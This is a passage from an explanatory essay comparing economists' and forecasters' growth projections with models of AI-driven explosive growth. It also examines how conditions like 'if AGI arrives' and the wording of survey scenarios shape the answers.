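| Livingston Survey, June 2026 | United States, next ten years | 2.00% |

The world figures come from Xinhua, and the OECD's US figures from 冯 (2026), in *经合组织：美联储本月加息25个基点，明年初再加息，2028年或可适度下调利率*. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs both surveys. The first is its *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), which polled 32 forecasters. According to Chinn (2026), in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, the November forecasts were still for continued growth, with a low probability of a decline. The Livingston figure is the only one in the table that covers a full decade, and the Philadelphia Fed notes that it hadn't changed since December 2025.

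AI already affects these forecasts, mainly through investment. Building a data center adds to GDP in the year of construction, whether or not the AI that runs in it ever makes another business more productive. The OECD says the AI investment boom has lifted world growth, and it expects the boom to help keep US growth above 2%. Acemoglu's formula instead measures the savings firms make by using AI. Adding his estimate to an official baseline would count some of those savings twice if the baseline already includes them.

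It is less clear whether the baselines are strictly unconditional. The OECD says AI could raise growth by more than it projects and warns that the investment boom may not last. It presents both possibilities as risks around its central figure. A mean would already include them, so the central figure is probably closer to the OECD's view of the most likely outcome than to a mean.

The ten-year figure of 2.00% has a similar problem. If the forecasters were reporting means and shared Ana's view of what AGI would do, giving AGI even a 10% chance would have raised their forecast to 3.8%. Perhaps they consider AGI very unlikely this decade, or expect it to have little effect on growth. But they may be reporting medians or most likely outcomes, which could stay at about 2% even with a 40% chance of AGI. The survey asks for a growth rate but not the assumptions about AI behind it, so we can't tell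 from the answers which explanation is true.

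## What models of explosive growth assume about AI

Acemoglu's formula includes what firms save by using AI but not how people use those savings, which is the main subject of models of explosive growth. In these models, people invest part of the extra output in more machines. Because the machines can do the work of people, output can keep growing without more human workers.

### How replacing workers speeds up growth

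A production function is a formula that relates an economy's output to the inputs that go into it. Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard one:

*Y* = *A* × *L*⁰·⁷ × *K*⁰·³

*Y* is output, *L* is the number of workers, *K* is the value of machines, buildings and other capital, and *A* is the level of technology. With these exponents, doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%. Davidson gives the example of handing out more laptops, which stops helping once there is nobody left to use them. Doubling capital and workers together doubles output, but an economy can't use its savings to increase the number of people.

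Now suppose that AI can do everything a worker does, and that anyone can buy an AI worker at a fixed price. Savings can then increase *L* as well as *K*. Once AI workers far outnumber people, we can treat AI workers and ordinary capital as a single stock of machines, and doubling that stock doubles output. If a dollar of machines produces *a* dollars of output a year, people save a share *s* of output, and a share *d* of the machines wears out each year, the growth rate is:

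*g* = *s* × *a* − *d*

Nothing on the right-hand side shrinks as the economy gets bigger, so growth doesn't fade as it does when only capital increases.

Erdil and Besiroglu work through an example with US data. They put the price of an AI worker at about $15,000, based on computer hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. With their other figures, a dollar spent on the best mix of AI workers and ordinary capital would produce about $1.50 of output a year. If people save 20% of output, the economy grows by 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30, or 30% a year.

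This calculation ignores wear and the cost of robot bodies. If the machines wore out at 30% a year, people would have to save 40% of output to get the same growth. The result also depends heavily on how much computation it takes to match a brain. If it took ten times the estimate, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and growth would be only about 6%, even without wear. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of computation halves roughly every 2.5 years. At that pace, the price of an AI worker would fall from $150,000 to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

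So far technology, *A*, has stayed constant, but it rises if AI workers also do research. A machine can only be in one factory at a time, but every factory can use the same idea. Doubling the machines therefore doubles output, and the extra AI researchers' new ideas raise it further. Growth then accelerates instead of staying at a constant rate.

Ideas get harder to find, which is an obvious problem for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this, using an estimate of how quickly research has become harder in the United States. They find that growth still accelerates if doubling all the machines raises output by more than about 60%. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model with automated research, output becomes infinite in a finite time. That can't happen, but Davidson argues that such a model can still be informative about the years before it breaks down.

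Davidson argues that a similar feedback loop operated for most of history. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which led to more output. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to reach 3%. From about 1880, people in the richer countries had fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer produced extra workers. AI workers would restore the loop, because extra output could be used to make more of them. The early data are poor, and Davidson acknowledges that many economists see a single jump around the Industrial Revolution instead of a long acceleration.

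### Where full automation comes in

The argument for explosive growth assumes full automation so that savings can buy more labor. If some essential work still needs people, savings can't buy more of everything the economy needs, and the shortage of human labor can limit growth elsewhere. Much of the dispute among economists is about how large that limit would be.

Korinek and Suh show how much growth depends on this assumption by changing only it in their model. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and AI takes over more demanding tasks every year. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, there is no limit to how demanding tasks can be, so people always have some work that AI can't do, and output grows by about 2% a year. In the baseline AGI scenario, human tasks have a maximum difficulty, which AI reaches after 20 years, and growth rises to 18% a year. In an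 "aggressive" scenario, AI reaches the maximum after five years, and growth accelerates sooner.

The 18% follows from the same formula as the earlier example. In their model, once automation is complete, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, and 10% of the capital wears out. Their equation for saving implies that people save 56% of output because the return on investment is high. Growth is therefore 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18. If people saved only 20%, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's example, growth would be zero. So the 18% depends both on AGI and on people's willingness to invest more than half of output.

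Korinek and Suh don't say how likely any of their scenarios is. They took the dates from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarizes the scenarios for a policy audience, describes the 20 years as the upper end of Hinton's range. Counting from 2024, the baseline scenario reaches full automation in 2044. Growth picks up before then, but comparing the 18% with estimates for the ten years to 2035 still means comparing different periods as well as different conditions.

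### GATE's output and its authors' beliefs

In Epoch AI's GATE model, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the computing power used to train it, adjusted for improvements in software. Each tenfold increase automates the same additional share, until AI can do every task. Users can change how much computing power full automation requires, which changes when it happens.

They can also switch on uncertainty, for example by having investors believe there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. This belief makes investors more cautious, but it doesn't add a 50% chance that AGI never arrives in the simulation. The simulated path always ends in full automation because, as Epoch AI explains in a footnote, the team is mainly interested in the transition to AGI.

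Growth in GATE takes off well before full automation. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% when AI has automated 50% to 70%. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth also takes off while AI does less than half of today's cognitive work.

In GATE, the premise that full automation is achievable affects growth from the start, through investment. By default, an imaginary planner chooses how much the world invests and knows in advance that the premise is true. Full automation would replace work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year, so the planner invests heavily to reach it early. In the simulation, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real plans at the time, was for $500 billion.

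The default path therefore departs from reality in its first year, and Potlogea and Ho don't defend it as a forecast. It has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they called "extremely unlikely" in June 2025. Cunningham reports that Ege Erdil doesn't predict the model's fast growth for the next ten years either.

Potlogea and Ho conclude that fast growth is hard to avoid in the model. They simultaneously included three factors that slow growth: uncertain investors, AI developers who capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers who never find other work. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and became explosive at around full automation. The model leaves out both AI's effect on technology in the rest of the economy, which would make growth faster, and delays in adopting AI, which would make it slower.

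They say that people who put the probability of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99% are probably overconfident, but they give no probability of their own.

### Davidson's 30% and Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds

The main works compare as follows:

| Work | Condition | Growth if it holds | Authors' probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | AI that can do any remote job by 2080 | Possibly above 30% a year for over ten years | 60% if the condition holds, 30% overall |
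| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI that can do most or all tasks this century | Possibly above 30% a year | 33% to 66% if the condition holds |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI scenarios | AI does all tasks after 20 or 5 years | 18% a year | None given |
| Epoch AI, GATE | AI can do all tasks, given enough computing power | About 30% a year by 2035 | None given |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | AI does almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | 15% a year | None given |

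The entries for Davidson and for Erdil and Besiroglu need some checking, because it is easy to misread what their probabilities refer to. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves describe Davidson's 30% as the chance of explosive growth "conditional on the development of sufficiently advanced AI systems". In Davidson's own text, it is an overall probability. He explains in an appendix how he arrived at it:

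1. He gives a 45% chance that by 2080 there will be a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do any task a top-quality human worker could do remotely. He chose 2080 to leave time for growth to build up before 2100.
2. If there is a virtual worker by then, he puts the chance of explosive growth at 60%. This combines an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause it with a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck gets in the way.
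3. If there isn't one, he puts the chance of explosive growth from some other cause at 2%.

Together these come to 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.28, which he rounds to 30%. The conditional probability is 60%, twice the figure people quote. A reader who mistook the 30% for the conditional probability and multiplied it by the 45% chance of a virtual worker would get about 14%.

Davidson's main text gives a lower probability of explosive growth, more than 10%, as does a shorter version of the report from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published it. This figure is the product of a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives in time and a chance of more than one third that explosive growth follows. Davidson is fairly confident of these minimums, while 30% is his best guess for explosive growth. He says that on a different day his best guess might have been as low as 15% or as high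 as 60%.

The 45% also dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. It is a weighted average based mostly on his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimates of when enough computing power would become affordable, and less on expert surveys and historical comparisons. Someone who now puts the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 at 90%, and agrees with Davidson about everything else, including the economics, would put the overall chance of explosive growth at 54%, nearly double his figure.

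Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, first published in 2023 and revised in 2024, gives two versions of its main probability. In the introduction, they put the odds of "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth" by the end of the century at about even. This probability is unconditional, because it covers both the arrival of the AI and the growth that follows. In the discussion section, they give a conditional probability, that explosive growth is "about as likely as not" given AGI this century. They add in a footnote that they find the unconditional view plausible but don't argue for it in the paper, so their arguments support the conditional version.

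Both versions can be true, because "about as likely as not" means anything from 33% to 66% on the scale they use. If explosive growth has a 66% chance given AGI and a 33% chance overall, the chance of AGI this century is 50%. With any lower chance of AGI, the two versions would contradict each other.

The conditional figure is a judgment about nine objections, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and people's preference for human-made goods. Erdil and Besiroglu rate five of them "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth (a 10% to 33% chance each) and four "very unlikely" (1% to 10% each). If those chances were 20% and 5%, and the objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevents explosive growth would be only 0.8⁵ × 0.95⁴, or about 27%.

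Erdil and Besiroglu settle on a figure above 27% because they think the objections are correlated. If large numbers of AI workers are very good at solving problems, they will probably find ways around most of the obstacles, and if they aren't, several obstacles may remain at once. The argument is reasonable, but Erdil and Besiroglu don't calculate how much it should raise the 27%. They do say that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low.

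### Forecasts of fast growth without an "if"

Some high growth forecasts are unconditional because they come from people who confidently expect very capable AI. An economist's low forecast for the same years contradicts these.

For example, Davidson describes a 2020 draft report in which Cotra defined "transformative AI" as AI that makes world output grow by about 20% to 30% a year. She put the chance of developing it at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. These probabilities are unconditional. If the growth follows quickly once the AI exists, and the economy otherwise grows by 2% a year, her figures imply mean growth of at least 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 11% for 2050.

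The Metaculus forecasters who gave about a one-in-four chance of a year of explosive growth by the end of 2035 also made an unconditional forecast. Hinton's May 2023 estimate concerns only when AGI might arrive and includes no growth rate. But anyone who is sure that AGI will arrive within his 20 years and accepts Korinek and Suh's model should expect growth of about 18% a year by the mid-2040s. For that person, the conditional and unconditional forecasts are nearly the same.

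Even with an unconditional forecast, it can be unclear where people disagree. Because Cotra's definition of the technology includes its effect on growth, someone could reach her 50% by being certain that AI will be able to do all human work by 2050 but giving it only an even chance of causing fast growth. Someone else could reach the same figure by giving such AI an even chance of arriving by then and being certain that fast growth would follow. An economist who expects 2% growth would have to argue with the first person about AI's effect on growth and with the second about what AI will be able to do.

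## What the condition "if AGI arrives" leaves open

One way to separate arguments about AI from arguments about growth is to have everyone forecast growth assuming that AGI arrives. But two people can accept that assumption and still imagine very different economies. Suppose survey respondents are asked how fast the economy will grow if AGI arrives in 2030. Before answering, they have to decide at least four things for themselves.

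### Four gaps in the question

The question leaves open whether AI is only able to do the work or is actually doing it. Dana imagines a tax office where software could process every return, but clerks still handle most of them because the law requires a human signature. Eli imagines the same office after the clerks have left and software processes the returns. Dana could therefore forecast 2% growth for 2031 without doubting AI's abilities.

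Even specialists confuse feasibility with adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor. It explains that full automation also requires economic deployment. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. One question asked about tasks and the other about whole occupations, and the median answers were 69 years apart.

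The condition also leaves open whether AGI can do physical work. Suppose a house costs $400,000 to build, including $40,000 for design and paperwork and $120,000 for labor on the site. AI that does only office work can cut the cost by at most 10%, while AI that also runs capable robots could cut it by up to 40%. Published scenarios differ on this. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, so in their model AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of US workers. The rapid scenario in Karger and colleagues' survey includes robots that can help in any home or factory in the world.

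The condition also leaves open how much AGI would cost. An AI lawyer that costs $2,000 an hour may match human ability, but few firms would replace their lawyers with it. Karger and colleagues therefore count an ability only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. That still allows a wide range of prices. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, ignoring wear, growth was 30% a year when an AI worker cost $15,000 and 6% when it cost $150,000. Even the $150,000 worker, if it lasted five years, would cost $30,000 a year plus electricity. That is less than most professionals earn, so both prices satisfy "no more than the cost of a human".

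Finally, the condition leaves open whether AI keeps improving after the date in the question. Suppose the AI of 2030 would raise output by half once every firm used it, and that adoption took ten years. If AI stopped improving in 2030, it would add about four percentage points to annual growth until 2040 and nothing after that. If it kept improving, growth could be even faster in the 2040s.

Karger and colleagues' scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but one of their questions is about growth from 2045 to 2049, so respondents have to make their own assumptions about the years between. Their other growth question covers 2025 to 2029, ending a year before the date the scenarios describe. Someone who expected most of the progress to come during 2030 could therefore accept the rapid scenario and still forecast almost no extra growth in that period.

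### How much should the condition include?

A survey designer could close these gaps by writing a longer condition, but a condition can also include too much. Cotra's definition of transformative AI includes growth of 20% to 30% a year, so a growth forecast conditional on such AI would only repeat the definition.

Including wide adoption in the condition has a similar, though weaker, effect. The inputs to Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario already include the share of tasks AI affects (50%), how often firms use it for them (60%) and the productivity gain where they do (0.8 on a logarithmic scale). Multiplying these by labor's 60% share of income gives a rough estimate of the productivity gain by 2030:

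0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 14.4%

That is close to the 13.4% from their full model, so once someone has accepted the inputs, there isn't much left to forecast.

If the condition covers only what AI can do, a forecaster still has to predict how widely firms will use it. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 firms used AI in about 10% of the cases where it could help. If use stayed at that level, the AI of the extreme scenario would raise productivity by only 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 2.4%. Even a forecaster who knew exactly what AI would be able to do would therefore face a sixfold range of possible productivity gains, depending on how widely firms used it.

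The choice of condition also changes what people appear to disagree about. Suppose Dana and Eli both give a 50% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all work by 2030. Both expect growth of 15% a year if firms widely use such AI and 3% a year otherwise. But if AI has the ability, Dana puts the chance of wide use at 20% and Eli puts it at 80%.

| Condition | Dana's probability | Eli's probability | Dana's growth forecast | Eli's growth forecast |
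| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can do nearly all work | 50% | 50% | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| AI can do nearly all work and is in wide use | 10% | 40% | 15% | 15% |

With the first condition, Dana and Eli seem to agree about AI and disagree about economics, while with the second they seem to agree about how AI affects growth and disagree only about how likely the condition is. Neither person's beliefs change between the two rows, and their overall forecasts stay at 4.2% for Dana and 7.8% for Eli. Any claim that the dispute is "really" about AI or economics therefore depends on whether the condition includes diffusion. Karger and colleagues' scenarios cover only abilities, so in their survey disagreement about diffusion counts as disagreement about economics.

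### Growth alongside AGI and growth because of AGI

Even a precise condition can be understood in two ways. Forecasters can condition evidentially, treating the arrival of AGI as evidence and estimating what else to expect in a world where it has happened. They can also condition causally, estimating what difference AGI itself would make if everything that didn't result from it stayed the same.

The answers differ because AGI is more likely to arrive by 2030 under some conditions than others. It probably requires heavy investment in chips and power plants, for instance, as well as governments that allow the construction, and both of these also affect growth.

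Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures. Growth is 2% in futures with neither AGI nor an investment boom. Half of the futures have a boom, which adds two percentage points to growth whether or not AGI arrives. AGI adds three points wherever it arrives.

| Future | Number out of 100 | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boom and AGI | 18 | 7% |
| Boom without AGI | 32 | 4% |
| AGI without a boom | 2 | 5% |
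| Neither | 48 | 2% |

Growth averages 6.8% in the 20 futures with AGI and 2.8% in the 80 without it. The difference is four percentage points, but AGI causes only three of them. The other point comes from the boom, which occurs in 90% of the futures with AGI and 40% of those without it.

A finance ministry that wants an overall forecast should use the evidential forecasts of 6.8% and 2.8%, because the law of total expectation works with them. A government deciding whether to subsidize AGI needs the causal effect, which is three points. If it used the four-point difference between the evidential forecasts, it would overestimate the benefit by a third.

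The difference between the averages can also understate AGI's effect on growth. If AGI by 2030 is most likely during an arms race, for example, it may arrive alongside trade barriers that slow growth.

It isn't always obvious what counts as an effect of AGI. In GATE, the imaginary planner invests heavily because it knows that full automation is achievable. If we compare that economy with one where nobody expects AGI, the investment is part of AGI's effect. If we compare it with one where people expect AGI but it never comes, much of the investment would happen in both economies, so that portion wouldn't count as an effect of AGI.

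Korinek and colleagues model AI's causal effect by comparing each scenario with the same economy without AI, which grows by 2% a year. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. They leave out business cycles and politics. A survey respondent who assumes rapid AI progress may well take both into account, since that progress could go along with a higher or lower chance of wars, recessions and new laws. So a survey's growth forecast can differ from a model's partly for this reason, even if both describe AI in the same words.

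A forecast conditional on rapid AI progress also includes changes that AI doesn't cause. In Karger and colleagues' survey, experts expect the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The researchers attribute only about half of that fall, around 10 million jobs, to AI, and expect some decline anyway because of demographic change.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

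A dispute in late 2025 showed how easily a condition can change between the question and the published result. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a group of experts about AI, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked the panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each one "as best matching the general level of AI progress". When it published the results, it said the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

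Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the experts hadn't said this. For one thing, the best-matching scenario may not match well. If AI ended up somewhat closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one, "rapid" would be the best match even if AI still couldn't do much of what that scenario describes. "Slow" would be the best match even if AI stopped improving altogether.

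Bouchard also objected that a share of votes isn't a probability, and gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it has. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might therefore answer 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely might answer 0%.

A forecaster who reported her mean for that question would answer 51%, which is also her probability of an eruption. The two match only because the volcanologists would be nearly unanimous and correct, and AI experts probably wouldn't be. Suppose a LEAP respondent sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it otherwise. Her mean for the share of panelists who choose "rapid" is 26% and her median is 10%, so neither equals her 20% probability of rapid progress.

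Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended asking about the panel's verdict, saying it lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. Without a verdict, people could still be arguing in 2030 about which scenario had come true. But he agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching".

titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, then took up the point about vote shares with the institute. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement. They now say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The correction changed the description of the result, but not the question or the answers.

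It also didn't resolve Bouchard's main complaint, that offering the slow scenario as the lowest option could push respondents toward expecting more progress. Even that scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Murphy replied that the question wasn't meant to cover extreme possibilities, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Only a test with different wording could show whether the options influenced the answers.

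These distinctions can change a growth forecast. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that "rapid" will be the best match, but only a 10% chance that AI will do everything in the description. She expects growth of 10% if AI does everything, 4% if "rapid" is the best match but AI falls short of the full description, and 2% otherwise. Her overall forecast is 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.0%. A researcher who combined her 20% probability with her 10% growth forecast for the full description would get 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6%.

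Karger and colleagues' survey, which the institute also worked on, avoids the problem with vote shares. Respondents estimate the probability that a panel of experts will choose each scenario as the best match more often than the others. But for the growth questions, they must assume that the scenario itself occurs. A respondent who took both instructions literally would give a probability for one set of futures and a growth forecast for a narrower one.

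## What forecasters predict when given the same scenarios

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public, giving them all the same three scenarios of AI progress. Of the economists, 43 study growth and technological change, 24 study AI, and two came from a list of well-known economists that included Nobel Prize winners. About half of the AI experts work for AI companies, and the others research AI policy. Superforecasters are people whose past predictions were unusually accurate. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran in the early 2010s.

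### The three scenarios

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, which included these abilities:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take a person five days | Better than every freelance software engineer |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs that make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research done in months or even days |
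| Robots | Can unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Can help in any home or factory |

Each respondent gave a probability for each scenario and four forecasts of US GDP growth, one overall and one for each scenario. They did this for two periods, 2025 to 2029 and 2045 to 2049. The survey asked for medians, whereas we don't know which statistic respondents to the Livingston Survey report. For the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, respondents also gave a 10th percentile, with a 10% chance that growth will be lower, and a 90th percentile, with a 10% chance that it will be higher.

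### Growth to 2030

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate scenario 47.4% and the rapid scenario 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. The median forecasts of annual growth from 2025 to 2029 were:

| Group | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
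| AI experts | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% |

Weighting the economists' growth forecasts by their probabilities gives almost exactly their overall forecast:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47

We shouldn't read too much into the match, because medians across people don't have to combine this way. The researchers also invited respondents whose overall and conditional forecasts contradicted each other to revise their answers, but the revisions changed the group figures only a little.

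The sum is more useful for showing how little the probabilities affect the forecast. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one adds just 0.13 percentage points of growth. Someone who was certain of rapid progress but accepted the economists' growth figures would forecast 3.3%, only 0.8 points above the economists' overall figure, so no change in the probabilities alone could produce a forecast of explosive growth.

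The choice of period is partly responsible. The first of the five years was nearly over when the survey began, and the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, a year after the period ends. Suppose the economy grew by 2.4% a year from 2025 to 2027, about the same as in the previous few years. To average 3.3% over the five years, it would have to grow by about 4.7% in both 2028 and 2029. A respondent could therefore expect growth to nearly double by the end of the decade and still answer 3.3%.

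Even the surveyed economists' overall forecast of 2.5% is higher than most others. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine forecasts for the same years from official bodies and private firms. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%.

The economists also expected a larger rise in productivity growth than Acemoglu does. Their median forecast was for TFP to grow 1.2% a year to 2030, up from a recent rate of 0.97%. That increase of 0.23 points is more than three times the 0.066 points a year that Acemoglu estimates, though the economists may have expected some of it even without AI. In the rapid scenario, they forecast TFP growth of 2.0%.

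### Growth in the late 2040s

The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 are easier to compare with models of explosive growth, because businesses would have had fifteen years to put the AI of 2030 to use.

| Group | Overall median | Median in the rapid scenario | 10th to 90th percentile in the rapid scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
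| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The economists' 3.5% would be a large change from today, but US growth averaged 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under the economists' rapid-scenario forecasts than under their overall forecasts. That difference is about $11 trillion a year. Still, 3.5% is far below the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenario or the 30% in GATE.

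The groups were further apart here than in the forecasts to 2030, and some individual answers were much higher than the group medians. A quarter of the AI experts gave a median forecast of 10% growth or more in the rapid scenario. A quarter of the economists thought growth had at least a one-in-ten chance of reaching 10% in that scenario.

The percentiles also leave out how extreme the top tenth of a person's forecast is. For the economists' overall forecast, the median 90th percentile in the late 2040s was 5%. Suppose an economist with that forecast thinks that if growth exceeds 5%, it will be 30%. Her mean would be about 2.5 points higher than if she thought it would be just above 5%, but all three of her answers would be the same. From these answers, we could tell only that she gives explosive growth a probability of at most 10%, which could mean 9% or practically zero. One economist wrote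 that the best case for 2050 was "material utopia for all" and entered it as 20% growth, adding that such numbers become somewhat meaningless.

### The respondents' reasons

The economists most often explained their forecasts of modest growth by saying that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to Karger and colleagues, a number of economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has.

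Another of the survey's questions shows how slowly they expect AI to spread. In 2024, people used generative AI for an estimated 3.35% of US work hours. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected 24% in 2030 and 62% in 2050. So in 2030, AI could outperform every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker, and people would still do three-quarters of their work without it. (The question concerns hours that people work with AI's help, so it may miss work that AI does alone.)

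Among respondents whose overall growth forecasts for 2030 were in the top fifth, many expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh the other obstacles. Some questioned whether US GDP would still be a meaningful measure, because it was unclear whether GDP would include production in space, or because the United States might no longer exist.

### Who answered and what they were shown

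Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted (3%) finished the survey, and the researchers excluded some of them for not meeting their group's criteria. The rate was even lower in the AI industry, where about 2,200 invitations led to 30 completed surveys. The low response isn't surprising, since the survey took eight hours on average, though experts were paid $100 an hour.

The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented regions and levels of experience, which made little difference to the results. But this weighting can't correct for differences in beliefs about AI. An engineer who thinks her company is about to transform the economy may be too busy to spend a day on a survey, and an economist who thinks the subject is overblown may not bother. We don't know which of them is more common among the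 97% who didn't take part.

The survey also displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, and the researchers acknowledge that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to it. A chart of past US growth makes 3.5% look high and 20% look implausible. If the display had an effect, it probably lowered the forecasts for the rapid scenario, but measuring that effect would require a version of the survey without the chart.

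The most important limitation for the dispute over explosive growth is that the rapid scenario isn't full automation. AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, but not all. In a fuller description from Karger and colleagues, AI can run businesses as well as highly competent chief executives, and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. That is probably more than the 50% to 70% of tasks at which growth becomes explosive in GATE. But in GATE, AI actually does those tasks, while the rapid scenario describes only what AI could do. The scenario also doesn't describe AI after 2030.

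The 3.5% forecast doesn't directly show whether respondents reject the economics behind the models' 30%. They could accept it and still expect firms to leave most of the AI unused, or expect AI to improve little after 2030. The researchers add that some people in the industry expect AI to advance well beyond the rapid scenario, so even the forecasts for that scenario may not represent those people's views.

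### A superforecaster's dissent

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, explained in a blog post why he disagrees with the results (Bayesian Investor, *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts*, 2026). He no longer had his original answers, so he published the ones he gave to equivalent questions in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, in February 2026. He gave rapid progress a 49% chance, moderate progress 48% and slow progress 3%.

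His median forecast was that the US economy would grow by 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make it about 260 times as large after twenty years. His 10th percentile was 11% and his 90th was 85%. Even the 11% is above the 7% that the median economist gave as a high figure for the rapid scenario in the late 2040s.

McCluskey's forecast for 2050 barely depends on the scenario. He expects AI and robots to replace most human labor during the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 is moderate or rapid, with perhaps a couple of years' difference. After that, he thinks the limit on growth will be something like how fast factories can build robots. His argument is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's, in which an economy that can make more workers no longer has to wait for its population to grow. He saw no sign that other participants had considered this argument.

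He suspects that many of them instead imagined AI progress stopping around 2030, "just in time" to spare them from making unusual predictions about later years. As partial support, he quotes an economist who thought AI would raise growth most while businesses were adopting it. The economist wrote that growth in the late 2040s would be much lower if the adoption boom came in the early 2040s than if it came later. This reasoning treats AI as a one-time gain, as most economists' ten-year estimates do.

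The group medians aren't enough to tell whether McCluskey's suspicion is correct. If AI stopped improving in 2030 and businesses had finished adopting it by 2045, growth in the late 2040s should be about the same in the slow and rapid scenarios. But the median economist forecast 2.0% for the slow scenario and 3.5% for the rapid one. Perhaps the economists expect AI to keep improving. But McCluskey could be right if they instead expect it to stop improving and take decades to spread, which would fit their forecast that the share of work hours assisted by AI will rise from 24% in 2030 to 62% in 2050.

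He thinks many of the survey's forecasts are too low by a factor of about ten. By his reading of the published charts, no other superforecaster gave the rapid scenario a probability as high as his, although one AI expert and a few members of the public did.

### Newer forecasts

The probabilities in the survey are already dated. The LEAP survey that McCluskey answered ran from February 9 to March 2, 2026, when the main survey was ending. It found higher probabilities for rapid progress:

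| Group | Median probability of the rapid scenario, main survey | Median probability of the rapid scenario, LEAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 10% | 20% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
| General public | 19% | 20% |

Karger and colleagues suggest that people may have started to expect faster progress, but the two surveys had different samples, which could also explain the difference.

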